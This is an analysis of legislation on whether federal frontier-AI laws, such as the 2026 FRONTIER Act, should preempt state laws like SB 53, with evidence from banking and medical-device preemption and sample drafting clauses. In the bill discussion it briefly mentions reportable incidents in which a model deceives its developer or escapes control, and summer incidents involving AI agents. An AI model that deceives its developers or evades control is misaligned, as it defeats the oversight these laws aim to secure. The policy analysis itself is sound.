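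Competition creates an error in the other direction. Di Maggio and colleagues found that where national banks had a large share of a county's market, independent lenders, which were outside the regulator's reach, responded by offering riskier contracts too. Because those lenders are the comparison group, the gap between them and national banks understates the total effect. Di Maggio and Kermani (2015), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, used the same 2004 rules to study whether easier credit drives local house prices up and then down. If it does, the falling prices would also have hurt people who had borrowed from independent lenders.

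The Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against abusive loans, reports that national banks' share of subprime lending (loans to borrowers with weak credit) rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007 in states whose stricter laws had previously applied to them. But a larger share doesn't prove that more people took out subprime loans, since the banks could have won customers from other lenders. None of these findings measure the benefit to borrowers who got a loan because of the looser rules and repaid it.

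Even so, the lending studies are a serious warning about replacing a strong state rule with a weak federal one, though they apply only partly to AI. The state lending laws restricted what lenders could sell, while the three frontier AI laws mostly require companies to disclose information. Companies freed from a disclosure rule don't automatically start selling more dangerous products.

### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

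The best evidence for federal protection comes from medical implants. In the 1980s, large chemical companies sold plastics and silicone to the makers of heart valves, artificial joints and other implants. Vitek, the leading manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued its supplier DuPont, which still had money. Similar suits followed over silicone breast implants. Many suppliers decided that selling to implant makers earned them too little to justify the risk of being sued, so they stopped.

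In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failed products wouldn't drive the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The number of patents for the affected plastics didn't fall, even at DuPont, because the plastics makers had many other customers.

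Implant patenting could also have fallen because patients and doctors had lost confidence in implants, or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. To check, Galasso and Luo used foreign implant makers as a second comparison group, since they faced similar demand in the United States but could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. American companies' implant patenting fell even relative to that of foreign companies, which makes the loss of suppliers the most likely explanation.

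In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from these suits if they had no part in designing or making the implant and their material wasn't defective. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this pattern only suggestive. The statistical evidence of a difference between the periods before and after the exemption is weak, and they didn't use foreign companies as a comparison for those years.

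They also estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure doesn't fully account for injuries patients avoided because fewer new implants reached the market, so it doesn't show whether the country was worse off overall.

The 1998 exemption was much narrower than a ceiling on all state rules. It protected companies that couldn't realistically judge the safety of every implant made from their plastic, and patients could still sue the company that had designed the implant. A chip manufacturer whose processors run an AI model is in a position similar to DuPont's, but a frontier developer is usually more like the implant maker, since it designs the model and knows the most about it.

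The comparison with DuPont does fit a developer that sells access to its model to thousands of small companies. If those companies could go bankrupt and leave the developer to pay for their mistakes, the developer might refuse to serve hospitals, for example. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. This risk would be a reason to limit the developer's liability for what its customers build, but not for dangers in the model itself.

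### Device safety after *Riegel*

No good study appears to have measured whether *Riegel* led approved devices to injure more patients or fewer. The 2008 ruling seems to allow a direct test, because it protected the makers of approved devices from most lawsuits but left the makers of cleared devices exposed. The closest research covers separate steps by which such a ruling could affect injuries.

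Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that mass litigation over approved devices fell significantly after 2008 relative to litigation over high-risk cleared devices.

Their data also show that a company facing a mass lawsuit became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same product category while the case was active, which was about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon after the case ended. The slowdown didn't spread to the company's other products, and its patenting didn't decline. This harm is real, but it is much smaller than the general decline in innovation that device manufacturers often predict.

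Devices introduced during or after litigation also looked safer, with fewer reports of death and injury, both in number and as a share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so fewer reports could partly reflect fewer users. Bad publicity might also have pushed a company to improve its products even without a lawsuit. If lawsuits do make devices safer, *Riegel* probably reduced patient safety somewhat, but that effect is inferred from two findings rather than measured directly.

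Companies and doctors appear to have reacted to the *Riegel* ruling. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals rose afterward in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, and that doctors changed how they treated patients with devices. The extra approvals could have brought patients useful treatments that manufacturers had been afraid to sell, or devices that deserved more caution, and a count of approvals can't distinguish the two.

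Evidence from the opposite change suggests that liability matters for safety. When FDA moved some low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, their makers no longer needed clearance but also lost a legal defense based on complying with federal rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared these devices with similar ones that FDA hadn't moved and found that serious injuries and other severe events declined. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, which can't escape a big judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones.

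Federal review and legal protection ended together, so their effects are hard to separate. A later round of reclassification helps separate them because companies had already lost the defense by then, and safety didn't detectably change in that round. But these were familiar products whose faults engineers already understood. Rogers finds that lighter review of newer devices can raise risk, so the study doesn't support relying on lawsuits alone for a new technology.

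The result for large companies is relevant to frontier AI because its leading developers have a lot to lose in court. But even they couldn't pay the damages from every catastrophe, and once a possible judgment is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one gives it no further reason to be careful.

### What a handful of developers changes

Researchers would struggle to repeat any of these studies for frontier AI. A federal ceiling would free every developer from state rules on the same day, leaving no comparison group like the independent mortgage companies. With so few developers, one company's bad year could also outweigh the effect of the law.

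Catastrophes are so rare that counting them is a poor way to judge a rule meant to prevent them. Suppose a state rule cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then about 90% with the rule and 82% without it. A decade without a catastrophe is likely either way, so it would be almost no evidence that the rule had worked.

The same difficulty weakens the claim that states are laboratories. If an Illinois rule changes the model that people use in Texas, Texas is no longer a clean comparison. States can still learn practical things, such as whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether a company can file a useful incident report within 72 hours. Those lessons are worth having before Congress sets a national standard, but they won't show how many disasters a rule prevents.

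### When to choose which

With the evidence this thin for AI, the choice has to rest mostly on the conditions that made ceilings work well or badly elsewhere:

| Condition | Favors a ceiling | Favors a floor |
|---|---|---|
| How state rules differ | They demand incompatible products | They demand more of the same thing |
| What the federal government has decided | It has examined the specific risk and weighed the costs of a stricter rule | It has set a minimum or only required disclosure |
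| How well people understand the danger | Well, and it changes slowly | Poorly, or it changes quickly |
| Which mistake is worse | Blocking a useful product | Missing a serious danger |
| Who is affected outside the state | People who pay for a rule that doesn't help them | People who benefit from a rule they didn't pay for |

These conditions can conflict. Appliance makers had a strong case for one national standard because separate production lines are expensive, and Congress could safely set one because regulators couldn't weaken it later. Mortgage lenders also wanted uniform rules, but the federal standard they got was weaker than the state laws it displaced, and borrowers and their neighbors bore the losses when the loans failed.

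The most important consideration should usually be whether the federal government has carefully decided how safe a product must be. If it has, a ceiling replaces a state's answer with a federal one that may be better. If it has made no such judgment, a ceiling leaves the question to the company, and the savings from uniform paperwork would have to be very large to justify that.

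## Judging the federal AI bills of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the main preemption proposal in Congress would have stopped states from regulating AI but created no federal rules to replace theirs. By December 2026, the main frontier AI bills proposed to regulate developers directly and leave stricter state laws in place. None of these proposals has become law.

| Date | Proposal | State laws blocked | How long |
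|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium, removed by the Senate | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | No end date |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft | Frontier AI laws, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | No end date reported |
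| November and December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Not applicable |

### From a bare ban to a draft with duties

The 2025 moratorium is the easiest to judge because it would have blocked state laws without placing any federal duties on frontier developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, Republicans tried again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed putting such a ban in the annual defense bill, and the ban did not pass.

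In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and preserved some state consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. The draft combined preemption of state laws with substantial federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names four more backers, two from each party. Large developers would have had to publish frontier AI frameworks, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed private organizations to audit them. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)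 notes that CAISI's own safety standards would have been voluntary.

eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes the draft's preemption clause, which covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The word "specifically" protected general laws, much as "expressly regulates" does in the spam statute. But "development" is a very broad subject. It would probably have covered California's AB 2013, which makes developers summarize their training data, as well as the three frontier laws. It was also unclear where development ends and deployment, which states could still regulate, begins. A state might have banned companies from deploying models that nobody had audited, and a developer would have answered with *National Meat*, where the Supreme Court treated a ban on selling meat as a rule for slaughterhouses.

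The draft's duties were weaker than the states' in some ways and stronger in others. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft exempted developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties, which state laws impose on anyone who trains a large enough model. Its reporting rules also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, but they did not limit reporting to incidents that caused actual harm.

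### What H.R. 9925 would require

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft's provisions on the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the bill on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day.

The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is at least as strict as the state laws on most of the main duties:

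| Duty | Strictest of the three state laws | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Report an ordinary incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Audit of compliance with the framework | Yearly in Illinois, from 2028 | Yearly, starting a year after enactment |
| Outside review of whether safeguards are adequate | None | At least every six months, for the largest developers |
| Emergency power to halt a model | None | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
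| Whistleblower protections | California and Illinois | None |

The bill restores deception to the list of reportable incidents. It also requires reports of stolen model weights and loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires them only when there is actual harm. The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

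The six-monthly reviews apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A licensed private organization would judge whether a developer's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much closer to a safety decision than anything in SB 53, although the government would mainly supervise the organization rather than judge the model itself.

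States would also help enforce the federal duties. A state attorney general who opts in would receive incident reports and could sue for the federal penalties. This would avoid the problem New York had with national banks, which it could sue but not inspect. But a weak federal lawsuit could hold up a stronger state one. If the U.S. Justice Department sues first, states cannot sue over the same violations while its case is pending, and if it sues second, the state's case stops.

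### What "new" means in section 9

Section 9 of H.R. 9925 bars states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, or what their tests found
- outside audits and verification, including any approval needed before release
- reporting safety incidents to a government

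The bill does not define "new", and the word has at least three possible meanings:

| Meaning of "new" | SB 53 as it stands | A later state copy of the federal duties | A later state law that requires more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created after the federal law | Enforceable | Barred | Barred |
| Beyond what the federal law requires | Enforceable where it asks for no more | Enforceable | Barred |
| Created by a state at all | Barred | Barred | Barred |

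In ordinary English, a law that took effect in January 2026 isn't new in 2027, so California would argue that Congress barred new state laws but left existing ones in force. The sponsors, however, meant to preempt existing laws too. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also describes the preemption as matching the functions the federal law "occupies", which sounds like field preemption, under which even an identical state rule fails.

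A judge who starts with the statute's text rather than a summary could still reasonably side with California. Developers would answer that a clause with no date is an odd way to protect existing laws.

Even if "new" refers to time, some state requirements are hard to classify. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but no developer has to comply until 2028. If Congress passed H.R. 9925 in between, a court would have to decide whether an obligation is created when the governor signs the law or when companies must first obey it. New York's regulators can also write rules under the RAISE Act, and any issued after the federal law passed would look new.

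The clause's meaning also determines whether the bill would leave a gap in protection. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would take effect on signing. The federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Existing state laws would cover the interval if they remain enforceable, but if the clause displaces them at once, large developers could go up to a year without a legal duty to have a framework. Two duties would start immediately: publishing a report with each new model, and telling law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

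All three meanings bar a later state law that requires more, so states can't tighten their rules whichever meaning a court adopts.

### Whether section 9 reaches damages suits

The words "other requirement" could include duties made by judges, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel* that a state's "requirements" normally do. But section 9 also exempts "generally applicable" laws and requirements that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and the duty to take reasonable care applies to everyone. Donna Riegel also argued that New York's duties were general, but she lost because the device clause had no such exemption.

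Suppose again that criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for a careless release. The claim would probably survive preemption, partly because careless release is not a matter of disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. A claim that the developer should have published a warning is more likely to be preempted, because it concerns disclosure. The hospital would need the exemption, and the developer would argue that it doesn't apply because a duty to publish particular facts about an AI model is no longer a general duty.

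A developer could also argue that the bill's sponsors deliberately removed protection for common law claims. According to Spiegelstuff's *House AI framework released* (2026), a summary of the June draft said that the draft did not preempt "common law remedies", and H.R. 9925 has no such phrase. The better inference is that the drafters did not intend to bar damages claims against developers, because section 5 expressly makes the licensed verification organizations immune from suit and the bill gives developers no similar immunity.

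That immunity is easy to miss because it is outside the section on state law. If a verification organization carelessly approved the model that shut down the hospital, the hospital could not sue the organization. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost only money could not sue even if the misconduct was deliberate.

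The exemptions also begin with the words "Nothing in this section", so they don't restrict what a court might infer from the rest of the bill. A developer could argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that the federal standard balances benefits against risks and that a verdict would upset that balance. The argument would be weaker than Honda's because a private organization, not a federal agency, would have struck the balance for a particular model. Adding a sentence that says nothing in the Act preempts state damages suits would remove most of the doubt.

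### What states would keep

Besides preserving general laws, section 9 lets states regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and decide which AI systems state agencies may buy. California, for example, might refuse to buy models from developers that hadn't passed a stricter audit, which would give companies that wanted the contracts a reason to comply.

States also keep whatever falls outside the three areas. AB 2013 would probably survive because the training-data summaries it requires mostly don't concern catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protections should survive too, since the clause covers a developer's disclosures and reports, and a whistleblower is an employee acting without the company's permission.

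The clause does not clearly stop a state from setting a safety level. In 2025 New York's legislature tried to ban the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Such a ban isn't a disclosure, auditing or reporting rule, so New York could try again. The state could not require a license or certificate before release, because section 9 expressly covers both.

The exemption for laws on the use of AI applies only if they impose no obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A developer would point to this condition, but it limits only that exemption and does not add a fourth area to the ban. A court could still find a conflict with the rest of the bill, so a state that relied on this reading would be taking a real risk.

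### Companies that the federal duties miss

SB 53 and H.R. 9925 define a large developer differently. California looks at annual revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. The federal bill looks at the previous 36 months and requires both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Consider two invented companies that have each trained a model above the computing threshold:

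| | Annual revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Under SB 53 | Under H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $600 million | $900 million | Large | Not large |
| Company B | $100 million | $3 billion | Not large | Large |

Company B resembles a well-funded laboratory with little revenue so far. The federal test handles this case better than California's because it would require the company to have a frontier AI framework, which California's would not.

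Under the federal bill, Company A would still have to publish model reports and report incidents, but it would not need a framework, a yearly audit or a summary of risks from internal use. If section 9 displaced SB 53, California could not restore those duties. The clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, so Company A would get the full benefit of the limit on state rules even though the main federal duties applied only to its larger competitors.

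The gap could grow because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If training becomes cheaper, more companies could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion, and neither the department nor a state could apply the framework duty to them. Raising the spending threshold to $2 billion would also exempt a company that had spent $1.5 billion.

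In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, supporters say that tying the duties to heavy spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork. This supports exempting Company A from the federal framework duty, but it does not explain why California should be unable to make a different choice about a company with $600 million in revenue.

### A narrower ban with no end date

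The sponsors narrowed the subject matter of the preemption between June and July, but they also dropped its three-year limit. Which version would restrict the states more depends on how long H.R. 9925 stayed in force.

Suppose states would otherwise add four useful duties on AI development at the start of each year, one of them in the areas covered by section 9. The June draft would block all of them for three years, with 4 duties blocked in the first year, 8 in the second and 12 in the third, or 24 duty-years in total. H.R. 9925 would block 1 duty in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third, and so on. Its total would reach 21 duty-years after six years and 28 after seven, so the narrower ban would have blocked more by the end of its seventh year. The comparison assumes that Congress would let the June draft's ban expire, which is doubtful given the history of internet taxes and credit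 reporting.

Federal regulators could make up for some of that loss. H.R. 9925 would require the Commerce Department to review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year and update them as it sees fit. But the bill doesn't require the department to tighten them, and it lacks a ban on weakening them like the one Congress enacted for appliance standards. Section 9 would also stay in force if a court struck down one of the federal disclosure duties on First Amendment grounds.

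### The arguments over preemption

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He wants the federal government to build the expertise and powers to deal with frontier AI risks, and he does not think states can substitute for it. But he judges the draft "net-negative as written" because it would displace so many state laws. He favors one-to-one preemption, which displaces a state rule only where the federal law has a counterpart.

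Bullock was much happier with H.R. 9925, calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in the sponsors' press release, though he still saw flaws. Section 9 comes close to one-to-one preemption by subject, since the bill has federal rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The preemption is not one-to-one by company, as Company A shows, and it may not be during the first year either.

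The sponsors' main argument is uniformity. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill's "clear, uniform" standards with a patchwork of fifty state rules, and Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan also argued that a policy needs both parties' support to last. The White House has also wanted uniform rules, but with few duties. Trump's December 2025 order asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Axios reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements.

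The cost of a patchwork looks small under the present state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and a developer can satisfy most of their duties by following the strictest version. A large developer under H.R. 9925 spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI development. The $5 million cost of adapting a report for all 50 states in the earlier example would be 1.5% of that minimum. Uniformity would be worth much more if states began requiring their own tests or approvals before a model's release, because conflicting requirements could delay it everywhere. That risk is a good reason to preempt state licensing, but a weak reason to prevent a state from requiring incident reports a day sooner.

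On September 16 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to make federal AI safety standards a floor that states could exceed. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups cited several whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents involving AI agents. They wanted the government, not companies, to set the standards, and they wanted independent audits to be mandatory. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

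That objection fits the 2025 moratorium better than H.R. 9925, whose duties on the largest developers are stronger than any state's. One of the signers, the consumer group Public Knowledge, had endorsed H.R. 9925, according to Capitol Releases. But the groups want a federal floor that also lets states address dangers Congress has not yet thought of, and H.R. 9925 does not assure states that they could.

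### A bill with SB 53's duties and a ceiling

A more modest bill would be a worse bargain. If the earlier example, a federal copy of SB 53 that works as a ceiling, had no end date, states would at first lose only the few duties on which New York and Illinois go further than California.

If the same bill had become law on September 29, 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53, its supporters could have truthfully said that it extended the strongest state standard to the whole country. No other state then had a comparable frontier law, and California's had not taken effect. Yet within ten months the bill would have blocked New York's 72-hour deadline and ownership filings and Illinois's yearly audits.

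H.R. 9925 contains all three of those duties. Its audit rules closely resemble Illinois's, including the limits on conflicts of interest and the 30-day deadline for publishing a summary. The sponsors probably borrowed from the states, though their June draft already provided for licensed auditors. A ceiling in 2025 would therefore have deprived Congress of some useful examples, as well as blocking the state laws.

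The hypothetical bill would take its duties from California's law and replace state frontier rules, making California's present standard the national maximum. States could not respond to weak frameworks by requiring an outside check. The bill would be a reasonable trade only if the alternative were no federal law and few other states were likely to act, but three states had already acted by July 2026.

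### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), who wants stronger regulation, criticized the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The draft's preemption mostly followed H.R. 9925 and would have displaced the three state frontier laws while preserving child safety laws. But it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which section 9 of H.R. 9925 doesn't clearly do.

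The draft's federal provisions were weaker than those of H.R. 9925. Outside evaluators would have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. To block a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on companies' security, failures to contain a model and the automation of AI research.

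The worst feature is a ceiling on state rules combined with no power to update the federal standard. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, argued that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could have tightened the rules, and Congress seldom revises a preemption law quickly. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

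### The bills that leave stronger state laws alone

Senators from both parties were also working on a safety bill. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it the following week. The bill is not among the three serious frontier bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed on December 4, so it had probably not been introduced by then.

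The earliest of those three is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. She released a summary on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. None of the three preempts stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, who call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

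These bills have much the same structure as H.R. 9925, with a regulator in the Commerce Department, outside or government evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. That structure does not depend on stopping states from requiring more, so a federal frontier law can work without a ceiling.

They also weaken the theory that developers will accept stronger federal duties only in exchange for broader preemption of state laws. From the moratorium to the December bills, the proposed duties grew while the preemption shrank, with Anthropic's draft as the main exception. The summer's incidents made AI safety more urgent for voters and gave supporters of regulation less reason to give up state laws in exchange for federal rules.

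But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. H.R. 9925 had three Republican sponsors and three Democrats. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by December 4, although Trahan said they were still talking. The SAFE AI Act was the only bipartisan bill of the three, with a single Republican sponsor. That pattern fits the older view that winning Republican votes requires preemption, though Obernolte may have had other reasons for staying off the bill.

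All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass. His administration has become more willing to make demands of developers. Hashim and colleagues describe its current practice as close to MONITOR's system of approvals, and a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This doesn't show that Trump would sign a law allowing states to demand more.

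A federal bill without a preemption clause could still limit state rules. If the Commerce Department approved a model under MONITOR, its developer could argue that a state ban on the model conflicted with the department's judgment about benefits and risks. The revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding safety standards, would give a developer less basis for that argument. The strongest federal bills therefore most need a sentence stating that approval is a minimum and that states may require more.

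## Drafting the clause: ways to set a floor, a narrow ceiling or something between

Congress could have prevented many of the disputes in earlier cases by adding a sentence or two to the statute. The wording depends on whether drafters want a floor or one national rule, but in either case they do better to settle these points themselves than to leave them to judges.

### Calling the federal duties a minimum

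The simplest way to set a floor is to give states permission:

> The requirements of this Act are minimum requirements. A State may impose additional or more protective requirements on frontier developers.

The federal hazardous waste law is a good model, but it preserves only state requirements that are "more stringent". If an AI law used those words alone, a developer could argue that an audit is a different kind of duty from a report, not a stricter one. Preserving "additional" requirements as well would address that argument. "A State may" is also safer than "nothing in this Act prohibits", because it is clearer evidence that Congress meant to let states burden interstate commerce.

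The main drawback of a floor is that companies still face several sets of rules, so they may fight the bill.

A ceiling in one federal law can also defeat a floor in another. The 1999 federal financial privacy law lets states give consumers greater protection than it does, but the federal credit reporting law still preempted part of California's 2003 statute. Drafters therefore need to check which other federal laws cover the same conduct.

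### Limiting a ceiling to listed duties

For drafters who want uniform rules, one-to-one preemption is the most defensible kind of ceiling:

> No State may require a developer to publish a frontier AI framework or report a safety incident on terms different from those that section 4 sets for that developer.

The credit reporting law uses two versions of this approach. Some of its provisions bar state rules on any "subject matter regulated under" a listed federal section. Others, which Congress added in 2003, bar state rules only on "the conduct required by" a listed section. Suppose a federal AI law requires incident reports within 72 hours, and a state also wants developers to keep a log of near misses. The first wording could block the log requirement because it concerns the same subject, but the second probably would not, because no federal duty covers logs.

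A list also avoids preempting laws that have little to do with the federal bargain. Bullock thought the June 2026 draft's ban on state rules about AI "development" would almost certainly have preempted a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have preempted state laws on children's use of chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Supporters of those laws would have had a reason to oppose a bill about catastrophic risk.

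The drawback is that states can't tighten the listed duties. That matters most for deadlines, which are easy to shorten. The case for uniform audits is stronger. Bullock points out that the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write audit rules, and he expects auditors paid by developers to compete by causing them the least trouble. Federal licensing could counter that pressure. A compromise would let states require audits of more companies, as long as federally licensed auditors carry them out.

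### Starting the bar when the federal duty starts

In July 2026 the auditing organization AVERI praised H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, but asked Congress to make sure that state laws "are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. A drafter could do that in one sentence:

> Subsection (b) applies to a State requirement only while a federal requirement on the same matter is in force and enforceable against the same developer.

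The dates in H.R. 9925 show why this is worth adding. If an identical bill became law on March 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have until August 28 to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The largest developers would also have to hire an outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, but they would have until a year after the department first licensed one with the capacity to do the work. If the department wrote the licensing rules on time and took six more months to issue a license, that deadline would fall around the end of February 2029. States could not impose a similar review of their own during those two years.

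The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 offers a model by leaving states free to regulate any workplace danger for which "no standard is in effect" at the federal level. The words "and enforceable" matter because FDA finished its menu-labeling rule more than three years before restaurants had to comply. The word "while" also restores state rules if a court blocks the federal duty, for example on First Amendment grounds.

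Companies would face overlapping rules for longer, but they would have a reason to press the department to finish its work. Restaurant chains had no such reason because preemption already protected them from differing state rules. The main risk is that an agency will rush out a minimal rule to trigger preemption. Congress can reduce that risk by writing the first set of duties into the statute, as it did for appliances.

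### Letting states apply for an exemption

H.R. 9925 gives states no way to apply for an exemption. The medical device law lets them apply, but in 1995 its exemptions protected only state rules on hearing aids. One weakness of that law is the word "may", which lets FDA refuse an exemption even when a state has met the conditions.

The Clean Air Act puts the burden on the federal government instead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must let California set its own emission standards for new vehicles unless it finds one of three faults, for example that the state doesn't need them. EPA has granted California more than a hundred waivers since the late 1960s. It refused one for greenhouse gases in 2008 but reversed that decision the next year. Other states may copy California's standards but not write their own, so manufacturers face at most two sets of rules.

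An AI law could borrow that presumption and add a deadline:

> The Under Secretary shall exempt a State requirement within 90 days of a State's petition, unless developers could not comply with both that requirement and this Act. If the Under Secretary does not rule in time, the exemption takes effect.

Companies would object that a strong waiver provision turns the ceiling into a floor with extra paperwork. Congress could compromise by letting only one state write an alternative standard, which other states could then adopt. But even a strong provision depends on political support. In 2025 Congress passed resolutions canceling three of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to phase out sales of new gasoline cars.

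### Requiring the federal standard to improve

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to review each drinking water standard at least every six years, and any revision must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection" of people's health. The yearly review in H.R. 9925 has no similar rule against weakening standards.

The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires a review every two years of which companies the law covers, but only to decide whether to raise the thresholds. California's approach is more balanced. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update SB 53's definitions, taking into account similar thresholds in federal law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Only the legislature can change the definitions.

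A federal clause could attach a consequence to a missed review:

> No revision may reduce the protection that these regulations provide. If the Under Secretary misses a review deadline, subsection (b) does not apply until the Under Secretary completes the review. Any State may sue to enforce this subsection.

This puts pressure on the companies that want the ceiling as well as on the agency, but it fails if the agency finishes each review on time and changes nothing. To make that harder, Congress could require the agency to explain in writing why it rejected any stricter rule a state had proposed. A sunset date is a blunter way to force a review, and Congress has often extended or removed such dates.

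### Lawsuits and implied preemption

A drafter who wants to preserve damages suits and prevent courts from inferring further limits should cover both:

> This Act preempts only the State laws that subsection (b) describes. It does not preempt any claim for damages under State law, and no agency may preempt State law by regulation under this Act. A developer may, without federal approval, take precautions beyond those this Act requires.

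The first sentence of the sample has a model in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which provides that it preempts no state law unless its preemption clause expressly does so. An AI bill needs similar wording because the sponsors' summary of H.R. 9925 already suggests field preemption. The sample's last sentence avoids the problem in *PLIVA*, the generic drug case.

No wording of this kind removes every conflict. If the Commerce Secretary ordered a developer to shut down a model, a state could not require the developer to keep it running.

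Drafters who want some protection for developers can limit it to the issues Congress decided in the federal law. For example, they could bar claims that a developer should have published more than section 4 required but allow claims that it released a model carelessly.

### Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties

State attorneys general can sue under H.R. 9925 only after they opt in under regulations that the Commerce Department "may" write but doesn't have to. If it never did, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in and that none could sue. A better clause would avoid the problem:

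> A State attorney general may sue to enforce section 4 whether or not the Under Secretary has issued regulations. A federal action does not halt a State action that is already pending.

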